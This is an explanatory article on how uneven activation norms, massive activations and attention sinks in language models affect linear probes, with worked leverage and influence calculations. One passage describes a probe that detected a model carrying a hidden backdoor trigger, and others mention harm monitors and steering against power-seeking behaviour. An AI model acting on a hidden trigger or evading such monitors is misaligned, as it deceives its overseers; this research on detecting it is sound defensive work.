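# Reliability of linear probes when activation norms are uneven

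## Linear probes and the claims made from them

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or what year the person it names was born. Training changes only the probe's weights and leaves the network frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method under that name for image classifiers, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network at once. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the idea to neuroscience work from the early 2000s that decoded what people were looking at from recordings of their brains.

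Some activation vectors are far longer than others, and a set of activations can vary thousands of times more along one direction than along another. A few training examples or directions can therefore determine what a linear probe learns, and the probe's main reported score may not show this.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each one. In Meta's open model Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector it received, so a token's vector at any depth equals its starting vector plus everything the blocks have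 added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector a network holds at one layer for one token or input, and in language-model probing it usually comes from the residual stream.

Before each block comes a normalisation step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the version in the Llama models as

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

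where ‖h‖ is the norm of the activation h, its ordinary Euclidean length. In Llama-2-7B the result always has length 64, the square root of 4,096, before a learned rescaling of the coordinates. An activation of length 10 and one of length 10,000 that point the same way give the block identical input. The block's computation thus depends on the activation's direction far more than on its scale, as McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, point out. Length still has some effect further on, because the block adds its update to the unnormalised stream, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

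This design does not fix the length of the residual stream vector, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) notes that it can grow with depth. A probe on the residual stream usually reads the vector before normalisation, so its output can depend on this length, which the next block largely discards.

### Making a probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated whether language models represent the truth or falsehood of a statement. They collected simple sentences such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", some true and some false, and ran them through the model. For Llama-2-13B, they kept one activation per sentence, from layer 15, at the full stop. The choice of token matters because when they used the last word instead, the largest variation in the data sometimes reflected that word, with sentences ending in "China" clustering together whether they were true or not.

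Stacking n such activations gives a data matrix X with n rows, one per example, and d columns, one per coordinate. Each row has a label y, here 1 for true and 0 for false. The researcher fits the probe on some of the rows and tests it on the rest.

The train-test split is essential because a probe has as many weights as the activation has coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, a least-squares probe can usually match any labels exactly, even random ones. It can still overfit when there are more examples than coordinates. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) predicted people's birth years from Llama-2-7B activations on 8,000 prompts. They scaled the target to variance one, so always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. Their least-squares probe had an error of 0.05 on the 80% of prompts used for training and 0.38 on the other 20%.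 A ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, had a higher error on the training prompts (0.27) but a lower error on the rest (0.28).

Many studies rotate which part of the data they hold out. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for example, divides its activations into five folds, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and reports the mean over the five rotations. Any preprocessing step that learns from the data must also be fitted on the training folds only. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) does this for standardisation, which rescales each coordinate to mean zero and variance one.

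### Four ways to choose the weights

Every linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Fitting methods differ in how they compute w. In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples, and pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·xᵢ + b))) is the probability a logistic probe assigns to example i being positive.

| Fit | Formula | What it does |
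|---|---|---|
| Least squares | minimise Σᵢ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² | minimises the total squared error |
| Ridge regression | minimise Σᵢ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖² | minimises squared error plus a ridge penalty, a cost of strength λ on the squared size of the weights |
| Logistic regression | minimise −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖² | makes the observed labels as probable as possible, usually under the same kind of penalty |
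| Mean difference | w = μ₊ − μ₋ | subtracts one class average from the other, with no optimisation |

The logistic formula is the one in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which averages the loss over examples. Emneby and colleagues sum the loss instead, so λ values from different papers cannot be compared directly. For example, the λ of 10,000 that they selected for their 8,000 prompts would be 1.25 with an averaged loss. Software often uses an inverse strength, C, so a small number means a heavy penalty.

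The four rules are more similar than they look. As the ridge penalty grows, the weight vector shrinks and its direction approaches that of the covariance between activations and target. For two classes with a share q of positives, that covariance is q(1 − q)(μ₊ − μ₋), a constant multiple of the mean difference. Logistic regression behaves the same way as its penalty grows. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the most heavily penalised logistic probe had a cosine of 0.999 to 1.000 with the mean-difference direction. With 100 examples per class, every penalty in that study reached a cross-validated ranking score of about 1, so choosing by score alone would have left the kind of probe to an arbitrary tie-break.

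With no penalty on the weights and classes that a flat boundary can separate perfectly, logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent, the direction of the weights converges to that of the boundary with the widest margin, a theorem that Marks and Tegmark draw on. The examples nearest that boundary determine the direction, and there may be few of them.

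Scaling w to length one gives the probe direction. The product w·x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the activation x and the probe direction. Doubling the activation's length doubles this product without changing the activation's direction.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It requires a threshold on the score, and it depends on how common the classes are. For example, if 95% of texts are harmless, a probe that labels every text harmless is 95% accurate.

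AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of all pairs of a positive and a negative example in which the positive scores higher, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, though the shift may push every example over the classification threshold and sharply reduce accuracy.

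AUROC also depends only on the ranking of scores, not their size, which matters when activations differ in length. If a test set has 100 positive examples, one with an extremely large or small score can change the AUROC by at most 0.01, but it could dominate a mean squared error. A probe can therefore have a good AUROC despite a few extreme scores in the test set, and the AUROC doesn't show whether similar examples in the training set determined the probe's weights.

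### Three claims from one score

Researchers use linear probes' good held-out scores to support three different claims about a network, but evidence for one does not support the next.

The weakest claim is that the property is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. A held-out score is the right kind of evidence for this claim, provided there is a baseline to compare it with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low and reviews several possible baselines. One is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses random labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. The gap between the real score and the control score is the part that memorisation does not explain. Even a large gap does not show which property the probe has picked up. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example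 of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be recognising individual words. Testing the probe on words that did not occur in training would help to distinguish the two.

Sometimes a user only needs information to be decodable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mean-difference detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model with a hidden trigger. Its training pairs asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, with "yes" or "no" as the answer, and did not need to mention the trigger. The detector identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Such a detector has to flag the right cases, and it can do so even if its direction has no special role in the network.

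A stronger claim is that the fitted direction is *the model's own direction* for the property. No score can establish this alone, because many directions may separate the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe how logistic regression can miss the model's direction when the network encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature then affects any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel this effect, which improves classification but moves the fitted direction away from the truth direction. The mean difference recovers the truth direction in this example because the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements and averages out. If the feature were more common among true statements, the mean difference would include it. Evidence for the claim has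 to come from checking whether different fits and datasets give the same direction, and whether that direction is close to one found by another method. In the birth-year experiment, Emneby and colleagues compared their probes with a direction trained directly on its effects on the model's output. Their ridge direction lay 26° from it. The least-squares direction was nearly perpendicular to it, at 85°, though that probe had the lowest error on the prompts it was fitted to.

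The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the property, meaning that its later computation depends on it. Barez and colleagues observe that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will decode these just as readily. Testing the claim therefore requires an intervention, which changes the activation along a chosen direction to see how the output responds. A negative result can mean that the probe found the wrong direction, even though the model uses the property. This happened with birth year in Llama-2-7B, where researchers barely changed the model's answers by intervening along the least-squares direction but did shift them by intervening along the reference direction.

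### Uneven rows and uneven columns

The data matrix can have uneven rows, where some activations have much larger norms than others, or uneven columns, where some coordinates vary much more than others over the dataset. Variance can also be compared along any direction, not just single coordinates. The variance along a unit vector v is the variance of v·x over the examples x.

Language model activations can be uneven across both directions and tokens. In the Llama-2-7B activations for birth year, the variance along the direction of greatest variance was 25,570, about 6,700 times the 3.83 along the ridge probe's direction. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations, which are values in a few fixed coordinates at a few tokens that exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude. These make the activation matrix uneven in both ways at once. McClendon and colleagues call confusing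 a token's overall size with the size of one coordinate "the easiest way to misread the phenomenon". When they removed the largest coordinate at such a token, its overall size changed by only about 5%, because other large coordinates accounted for the rest.

Either kind of unevenness can occur without the other. Activations that all have length one but crowd around a single line through the origin have perfectly even rows and very uneven columns. If each point in a round cloud is multiplied by its own random factor, the rows become uneven, but the variance is still equal in every direction. The usual repairs therefore fix only part of the problem. Length normalisation, which divides each activation by its norm, evens out the rows but can leave the columns as uneven as before. Standardisation evens out the coordinates, but directions that combine several coordinates can still differ widely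 in variance, and long rows can stay long.

A least-squares or ridge probe with a fitted constant b has the same weights as one fitted to activations with their average subtracted, so in these fits a row's distance from the average matters more than its distance from zero. A row far from the average has high leverage, meaning that its own label largely determines its fitted value. Uneven columns affect the probe through its weights. Along a direction in which the activations barely vary, a probe needs a very large weight to change its predictions noticeably, and least squares does not penalize large weights.

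## Why some activations are much longer than others

In many language models, the first token has a far longer activation than nearly all the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm rose from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, close to ten times the norm of other tokens. Some full stops and line breaks also have unusually long activations. The extra length comes from massive activations, and Sun and colleagues call the tokens that carry them spike tokens.

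### How a spike forms

In Llama-2-7B, spikes appear in layer 2, where the feed-forward block adds extreme values to the residual stream at a few tokens. Later blocks can only add to the stream, and their additions to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the extreme values persist. In layer 31 of 32, another feed-forward block cancels the spikes by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, the spikes appear in layer 7 and are canceled in the same way in layers 35 and 36. A probe on a middle layer therefore reads the stream while the spikes are present.

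The process starts with attention, which lets each token draw on itself and the tokens before it. An attention head gives each of these tokens a weight, with the weights summing to one, and outputs a weighted sum of vectors computed from them. The first token has nothing before it, so it gets all the weight. For that token, the whole attention block reduces to multiplication by a matrix that is the same for every text. Sun and colleagues found that this matrix steers first tokens towards a particular direction, s.

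Other tokens average over several vectors, and averaging cancels much of what those vectors do not share. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, worked this out for a simplified case in which every vector has length one and the same cosine α with a common axis. If pᵢ is the weight on token i, the expected squared length of the attention output is

α² + (1 − α²) Σᵢ pᵢ²

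For the first token, the sum is 1, so the expression equals 1. For a token that spreads its weight evenly over 64 tokens, the sum is 1/64, so the expression is only slightly larger than α². In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length of the first attention block's output fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.59 at position 64.

The feed-forward block then amplifies this modest difference. In Llama models, it computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through a smooth gate called SiLU, and multiplies the results. If the gate leaves its input nearly unchanged, every output coordinate is a quadratic function of the block's input h. Sun and colleagues found that for the spike coordinates a single direction s dominates this function, so that output coordinate k is roughly

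λₖ (s·h)² = λₖ d cos²θ

where λₖ is a large constant, s has length one, θ is the angle between h and s, and d appears because normalisation has already set the length of h to √d. With d at 4,096, an input that points exactly along s produces 4,096 λₖ. An input in a random direction produces about λₖ on average. The spike coordinates all share nearly the same s, which explains why they become extreme together and in nearly fixed ratios.

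Sun and colleagues tested whether the word itself matters by putting every vocabulary item in the first position. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items became spike tokens, and the share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. The same items rarely spiked at later positions. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

Full stops and line breaks also end up with activations along s, but through a different mechanism. Their starting vectors line up with the learned rescaling that follows normalisation, which makes them unusually large inputs to the early attention blocks. Many heads then put most of such a token's attention weight on the token itself. This leaves it almost as isolated from other tokens as a first token is, and the same kind of fixed map pushes it towards s.

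Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute this account of the trigger and the gate's role. They examined six models and found that the gate leaves its input nearly unchanged in only one. They traced the spike to a single input coordinate. In Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 of one first token's normalised vector was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1,742 did not. In their derivation, too, the output grows with the square of the trigger value, and both accounts have a feed-forward block turning a moderate input into an extreme output.

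Large activations can also arise outside the feed-forward block. Baroni and colleagues attributed the largest jump in GPT-2 Medium to attention in layer 3. Sun and colleagues trained a model without feed-forward blocks and still found values of up to 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design.

### Attention sinks

Spike tokens are often attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention from later tokens regardless of their meaning. Normalisation links the spikes to this attention. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates with one value of 2,000 and the rest around 1, normalisation turns the large value into about 64 and the others into about 0.03. In an ordinary token, those other values would be about 1 after normalisation. Little of the spike token's own content is left, so the next block receives almost the same input from every spike token. Attention heads can easily distinguish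 this input from all others, and a head with nothing useful to retrieve can put its weight there.

However, a token can become an attention sink without a long activation vector. When Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation step at the end of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the proportion of attention that formed sinks barely changed (46.0% to 44.7%). Peng and colleagues describe an experiment in which preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens made it a sink, but scaling up its norm alone did not. A sink in an attention map is therefore a reason to check the norms, but it does not show that they are large.

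Many models, including Llama and Mistral but not Qwen or Pythia, also place a special beginning-of-sequence token before every text. Peng and colleagues removed this token and measured the share of attention heads that still put more than 30% of their weight on the first position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell only from 94% to 89%, and it hardly changed from the third layer on. The first word had become the attention sink and taken on the large norm. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute this drop to Mistral's sliding attention window, which prevents later tokens in long texts from attending to the first token, so that the sink came to depend on the special token itself.

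*Secondary sinks* appear later in the network and can occur anywhere in a text. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found them while studying long reasoning traces, in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 had ordinary norms until layer 22, where a feed-forward block turned their activations towards the first token's direction and made them far longer. The study's sinks had norms at least ten times that of the average token. Secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and mostly fell on tokens with little meaning. They occurred in the Qwen line and the related QwQ, but not in Llama-3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. They were weak or absent in small base models and more prominent after extra training on mathematics.

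### Why long vectors do not disrupt the model

Normalisation divides out a spike token's length before the next block, but a probe on the raw residual stream still receives the full-length vector. To test how much the long vectors depend on this step, Baroni and colleagues replaced the division in GPT-2 models with division by a fixed number, one block at a time, briefly retraining the models along the way. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm then stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. Their training also penalised uneven lengths, but the same change occurred without the penalty. The long first token therefore seems to depend on a normalisation step that stops its length from affecting the next block.

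Longer vectors also have more stable directions. Peng and colleagues show that a small change perpendicular to a vector shifts its normalised version by an amount inversely proportional to the vector's length. The same change therefore has a tenth of the effect on a vector ten times as long.

Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, split the residual stream of small models into a scratch stream and a protected stream, and only the protected stream produced the output. Massive activations still formed in the protected stream, though they were smaller than in a standard model and more concentrated on the first token. Vemula takes this as evidence that they serve a function and are not just a side effect of using one stream for both scratch work and output. But another model in the same study, which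 normalised the vectors used to compute attention weights, nearly eliminated the concentration on the first token and predicted text about equally well. Sun and colleagues also sharply reduced massive activations without worsening prediction. The evidence suggests that models readily develop massive activations but don't need them to be so large.

### Differences between models

The size of the spikes varies widely. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes spike tokens reaching hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens, far more than the tenfold difference in GPT-2 Medium. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compare the largest single values across networks, and the second also covers image models. The figures below are for single coordinates, so the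 norms are at least as large.

| Network | Largest value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (image network without attention) | about 15,000 | *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 8,000 | Li and Subramani |
| A GPT model | about 6,000 | *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* |
| Llama-style 7B model, trained for the study | 3,818 | Sun and colleagues |
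| ViT Small (vision transformer) | about 2,000 | *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 400 | Mao and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 to 40 | Li and Subramani |

The largest activation values grow with model size within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, but they also depend on training. When Sun and colleagues trained their 7B model without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the maximum rose from 3,818 to 12,275. When they computed the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024, the maximum reached 38,470. A researcher therefore cannot infer one model's norms from those of another model of the same size.

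Vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, also produce extreme values. Vemula mentions a remedy in which designers add spare "register" tokens to absorb the long vectors. The first-token explanation does not apply to them, because patches in a standard vision transformer can attend to one another in both directions, so no patch is isolated merely because it comes first.

### A few long vectors can dominate the variance

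Li and Subramani collected activations at nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences and counted the principal components needed to account for 90% of the variance. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered from most variance to least. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one component was enough. It took 2,051 of the 4,096 components in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2,279 in OLMo-2-7B.

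A few spike tokens can produce such a result. Suppose 1% of activations lie at the same distant point, 100 times as far from the centre of the others as those others typically are. Their squared distance is 10,000 times as large, so they account for about 99% of the total variance. If they were only 10 times as far away, they would still account for about half. All of that variance lies along one direction, because spike tokens point nearly the same way.

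The low figure for Llama-3-8B in the table is surprising, since Sun and colleagues found that almost any token spikes at the start of a text in that model. The likely explanation is that Li and Subramani read nouns and verbs, which can't come first in Llama because a special token occupies that position. In Qwen and Pythia, a noun that opens a sentence is the first token, so its spike can enter the data. This explanation is inferred from how they collected the data. They did not test it, and it may not explain OLMo-2. If it is right, the same sentences can produce extreme outliers in a probe's data from one model but not from another.

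### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension is a coordinate with extreme values for most inputs, not just for a few tokens. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied these dimensions in the last layer of eight models. It counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 texts was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. Most were not outliers in earlier layers.

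In most of the models, these coordinates raise the probability of common words such as "the" and "in". Setting the 38 outlier coordinates of a Qwen 14B model to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing 38 random coordinates had almost no effect.

Outlier dimensions affect a probe differently from spike tokens. A coordinate that equals 500 in every activation adds to every norm but has no variance, so the probe's constant b can absorb it. It creates uneven columns only if its value varies between inputs. Many outlier dimensions do vary, because their values correlate with how common the predicted word is. Probing the last layer avoids most massive activations but can introduce a few high-variance coordinates related to word frequency.

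Researchers knew of outlier dimensions before they described massive activations in current models. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported two in BERT-base, a 2018 language model, at coordinates 308 and 381. Up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates. In the related model RoBERTa, zeroing 48 normalisation parameters at such coordinates raised the prediction loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 random ones raised it only to 2.00. BERT normalises the output of each layer, so its token activations cannot vary in length as freely as those in a current model's residual stream. These results therefore concern differences in scale between coordinates more than differences in length between tokens.

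### Which activations reach the probe

Whether a probe's data includes long vectors depends largely on which tokens the researcher takes activations from. If every token becomes a separate training example, at least one row in 64 is a first token in a dataset of 64-token texts. The first token cannot attend to anything after it, so its activation has no information about the rest of the text, such as whether the sentence is true.

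Mean pooling averages the activations of all tokens in a text, so it includes the first token in every example. A first token of norm 3,600 contributes a vector of length 360 to the average for a ten-token text and 36 for a 100-token text. Since this vector points in nearly the same direction each time, the pooled activation partly encodes the length of the text. A probe could therefore rely on text length if one class had shorter texts. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies tested it on a probe.

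Reading only at punctuation is harder to judge, because delimiters can become spike tokens but many do not. Marks and Tegmark's probes could tell true statements from false ones using the activation at the full stop in Llama-2-13B, so those activations still held information about the sentence. The risk arises when some full stops in a dataset spike and others do not, which a plot of the norms at the chosen layer would show.

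The safest simple choice is to read one meaningful token well inside the text, such as the last word of the statement, and to leave out position 0 whether or not the model uses a special token. Deleting the special token from a Llama model's input makes the problem worse, because the first word then becomes the spike. Chat formats also need to be checked for sinks, since Wong and colleagues found that the second and third tokens in DeepSeek-14B, which came from its chat template, were also sinks. For long reasoning traces from Qwen models, a researcher can use that study's test, which flags any token whose activation has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's activation at the same layer. The test also finds secondary sinks, which can remain after the first token and all punctuation are removed.

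## How a long activation changes a fitted probe

How a long activation changes a probe depends on the fitting method and on whether the activation's label fits the pattern in the other examples. A long activation can greatly change a mean-difference probe's direction even when its label is correct. It may not change a least-squares probe at all, even though its label alone determines the probe's fitted value for that example. These effects follow from the algebra of linear fits, but researchers have tested few of them directly on language models.

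### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 100 activations with two coordinates, and the class depends only on the first. Fifty positives lie at (1, 0) and 49 negatives at (−1, 0). The last negative lies at (−1, 100), with a very large second coordinate, as it might have at a spike token. The labels are +1 and −1, and the probes have no constant b. An ideal probe would point along (1, 0).

The average positive is (1, 0) and the average negative is (−1, 2), so the mean-difference weights are (2, −2). One example in a hundred has turned the probe direction by 45°. Training accuracy does not reveal this, because ordinary positives score 2, ordinary negatives score −2 and the long negative scores −202, all on the correct side of zero. Accuracy on a test set of ordinary examples would also be perfect. But a later positive at (1, 100) would score −198 and be misclassified. Length normalisation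 shrinks the long example to about (−0.01, 1), which reduces the turn to 0.6°.

The least-squares weights stay at (1, 0) because they already match all 100 labels exactly. If someone mislabels the long example as positive, the weights become (1, 0.02), which again match every label. This turns the direction by only 1.1°, but the second weight now adds 2, the full gap between the labels, to the score of any later example whose second coordinate is 100. A later negative example at (−1, 100) would score +1 instead of −1.

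| Probe | Turn with the correct label | Turn with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 45° | 45° |
| Mean difference after length normalisation | 0.6° | 0.6° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 27° | 27° |
| Logistic, λ = 0.01 | 0.9° | 1.9° |
| Least squares | 0° | 1.1° |

If the probe turns, it turns away from the long example when that example is labelled correctly and towards it when the label is wrong. With the correct label, the tangent of the ridge probe's angle is λ/(λ + 9,900), so the angle grows from 0° with no penalty towards the mean difference's 45° as the penalty increases. The logistic probe, fitted with the averaged loss, turns by only 0.9°, but that is enough to give a later positive at (1, 100) a score of −1.4, while ordinary positives score 2.8.

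### Leverage

Least squares computes its fitted values from the labels by a single matrix multiplication. Without a constant b, the fitted values are

ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

and Xᵀ is the data matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y. The leverage of example i is the i-th entry on its diagonal:

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) describes the leverage hᵢ of example i as the amount its fitted value rises when its label rises by 1. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. If no coordinate is a linear combination of the others, the leverages add up to d, the number of coordinates, or to d + 1 if the probe has a constant term.

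In the worked example, the long activation has leverage 1 and each of the others has leverage 1/99. Leverage 1 means that the fit passes through the example's label whatever that label is. With its correct label of −1, the long activation did not change the probe, because the other 99 examples already predicted that label. Leverage depends on the activations and not the labels, so it measures only how much a label could change the fit.

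Leverage also explains why a probe fits its training data better than new data. The probe's error on a training example is 1 − hᵢ times the error it would make on that example if trained without it. In the birth-year experiment of Emneby and colleagues, the least-squares probe had 6,400 training prompts and 4,096 coordinates. With a constant term, the average leverage would be 4,097/6,400, or 0.64. If every prompt had about this leverage, the mean squared error on the training prompts would be 0.36², or 13%, of the error on new ones. They reported a training error of 0.05, which is 13% of the held-out error of 0.38.

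#### Length relative to spread

Ridge regression adds λ to the formula:

hᵢ(λ) = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ

where I is the identity matrix. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, use a version of this quantity to pick varied texts for training language models. They prove that it splits into a sum over principal directions. In the notation used here,

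hᵢ(λ) = Σₖ (vₖ·xᵢ)² / (sₖ² + λ)

where vₖ is the k-th principal direction and sₖ² is the sum of (vₖ·x)² over the training examples. Their own version divides XᵀX by n and scores texts that are not yet in the dataset, so its values can exceed 1.

Each term compares the example's squared length along one direction with the sum of the squared lengths of all the examples along it. Suppose 1,000 activations have a variance of 25,000 along one principal direction and 4 along another. With no penalty, being 20 units from the average along the first direction adds 400/25,000,000, or 0.000016, to an activation's leverage. Being 20 units from the average along the second adds 400/4,000, or 0.1, which is 100 times the average contribution of a direction. An activation of ordinary norm can therefore have high leverage if it differs from the others along a direction in which they barely vary, while a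 very long one can have low leverage if many others are equally long in the same direction.

#### Standardisation and length normalisation

Standardisation leaves least-squares leverage unchanged. Rescaling the coordinates replaces X with XA for some invertible matrix A, and A cancels out of the hat matrix:

XA(AᵀXᵀXA)⁻¹AᵀXᵀ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

If the probe has a constant, subtracting the average has no effect either. Mourtada notes that the best achievable worst-case error also stays the same after any such change of coordinates. Standardising the data therefore doesn't protect a least-squares probe from an outlying example, because the predictions are exactly the same. With a ridge penalty, the rescaling no longer cancels out, because λ applies to the rescaled weights.

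Length normalisation can change leverage a great deal because it multiplies each row by a different number, which multiplying by a matrix A cannot do in general. Suppose the 99 ordinary examples above had second coordinates of +1 or −1 in about equal numbers. Length normalisation would then reduce the long example's leverage from about 0.99 to about 0.02, the average for 100 examples and two coordinates. In the original version, where every ordinary example has a second coordinate of exactly zero, the long example keeps leverage 1 after normalisation because it is still the only one with a nonzero second coordinate.

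#### More coordinates than examples

Many probes have fewer training examples than coordinates. XᵀX then has no inverse, and software usually picks the smallest weights that fit. If no activation is a linear combination of the others, the probe can match any labels, and every leverage is 1. With 200 activations of 4,096 coordinates, unpenalised leverage therefore can't show which examples matter. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* makes a related point about Cook's distance, a standard measure of an example's influence that relies on the ordinary least-squares fit. Ridge leverage can still differ between examples, because it depends on their lengths relative to λ.

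Even with thousands of examples, and more examples than coordinates, an error bar on a probe's score can be wrong if it assumes normal errors. The score on a new activation is a weighted sum of the probe's fitted weights, so errors in those weights carry into the score. *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (Lei, Bickel and El Karoui, 2016) cites Huber's 1973 proof that the errors in least-squares weights become jointly normal as the data grow only if the largest leverage goes to zero. The largest leverage is at least the average, d/n, so it cannot go to zero when the number of coordinates d grows in proportion to the number of examples n.

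### What happens when one example is removed

An example's influence is the change in the probe from removing it from the training set. The same derivation works for any smooth convex loss. Suppose a probe with no bias term has weights w that minimise the total loss over the examples plus λ‖w‖². Let w₍₋ᵢ₎ be the weights after training without example i.

At each minimum, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel. The two conditions differ by one term, gᵢxᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the example's score under the full fit. The change in weights has to make up for this term. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slopes respond to a small change in the weights. If A is the Hessian of the penalised loss without example i, then

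w − w₍₋ᵢ₎ ≈ −gᵢ A⁻¹ xᵢ

*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) gives this formula with the loss averaged over examples, and traces it to earlier work. For Gaussian data and losses with bounded derivatives, the formula's error in the weights is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. For squared loss the formula is exact, because the Hessian does not depend on the weights.

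A large slope means that the current probe fits the example badly. The factor A⁻¹ makes the change largest in directions where the other examples and the penalty give little resistance. For ridge regression, the formula can be rewritten in terms of leverage:

w − w₍₋ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ xᵢ eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ(λ))

where eᵢ is the label minus the fitted value. An example with high leverage can have a small eᵢ because the fit has bent to accommodate it, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ undoes this effect. Searching for the largest training errors can therefore miss the examples that changed the probe most. The mislabelled point at (−1, 100) had a least-squares training error of exactly zero.

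### How each fit responds to length

A mean-difference probe has no loss, so an example's influence does not shrink when the probe already classifies it correctly. If a class has m examples with average μ, adding another example xᵢ moves the average by (xᵢ − μ)/(m + 1). This shift is proportional to the example's distance from the average. The example's label determines which class average moves, and therefore whether the probe turns towards the example or away from it.

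Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested how bad training data affect mean-difference directions in three language models. They used the directions for steering, which means adding them to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Each direction came from 800 pairs of responses with and without a behaviour such as power seeking. When they swapped the labels in some of the pairs, the vector turned little but became much shorter. This is expected, because swapping a random share ε of the pairs multiplies the expected difference by 1 − 2ε. Swapping 30% would leave 40% of the length. The change in length matters a great deal for steering but would not affect a probe's AUROC.

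Replacing responses with random characters also shortened the direction without turning it much. The direction turned when the bad examples all came from a different behaviour and so shared a direction of their own. In a preliminary test, Anderson and colleagues turned the direction by a chosen angle by placing a distant cluster of artificial activations that made up 30% of the data. Steering became less effective as the angle grew. They did not test a single long activation, but their results fit the formula, in which scattered errors tend to average out but distant errors in a common direction do not.

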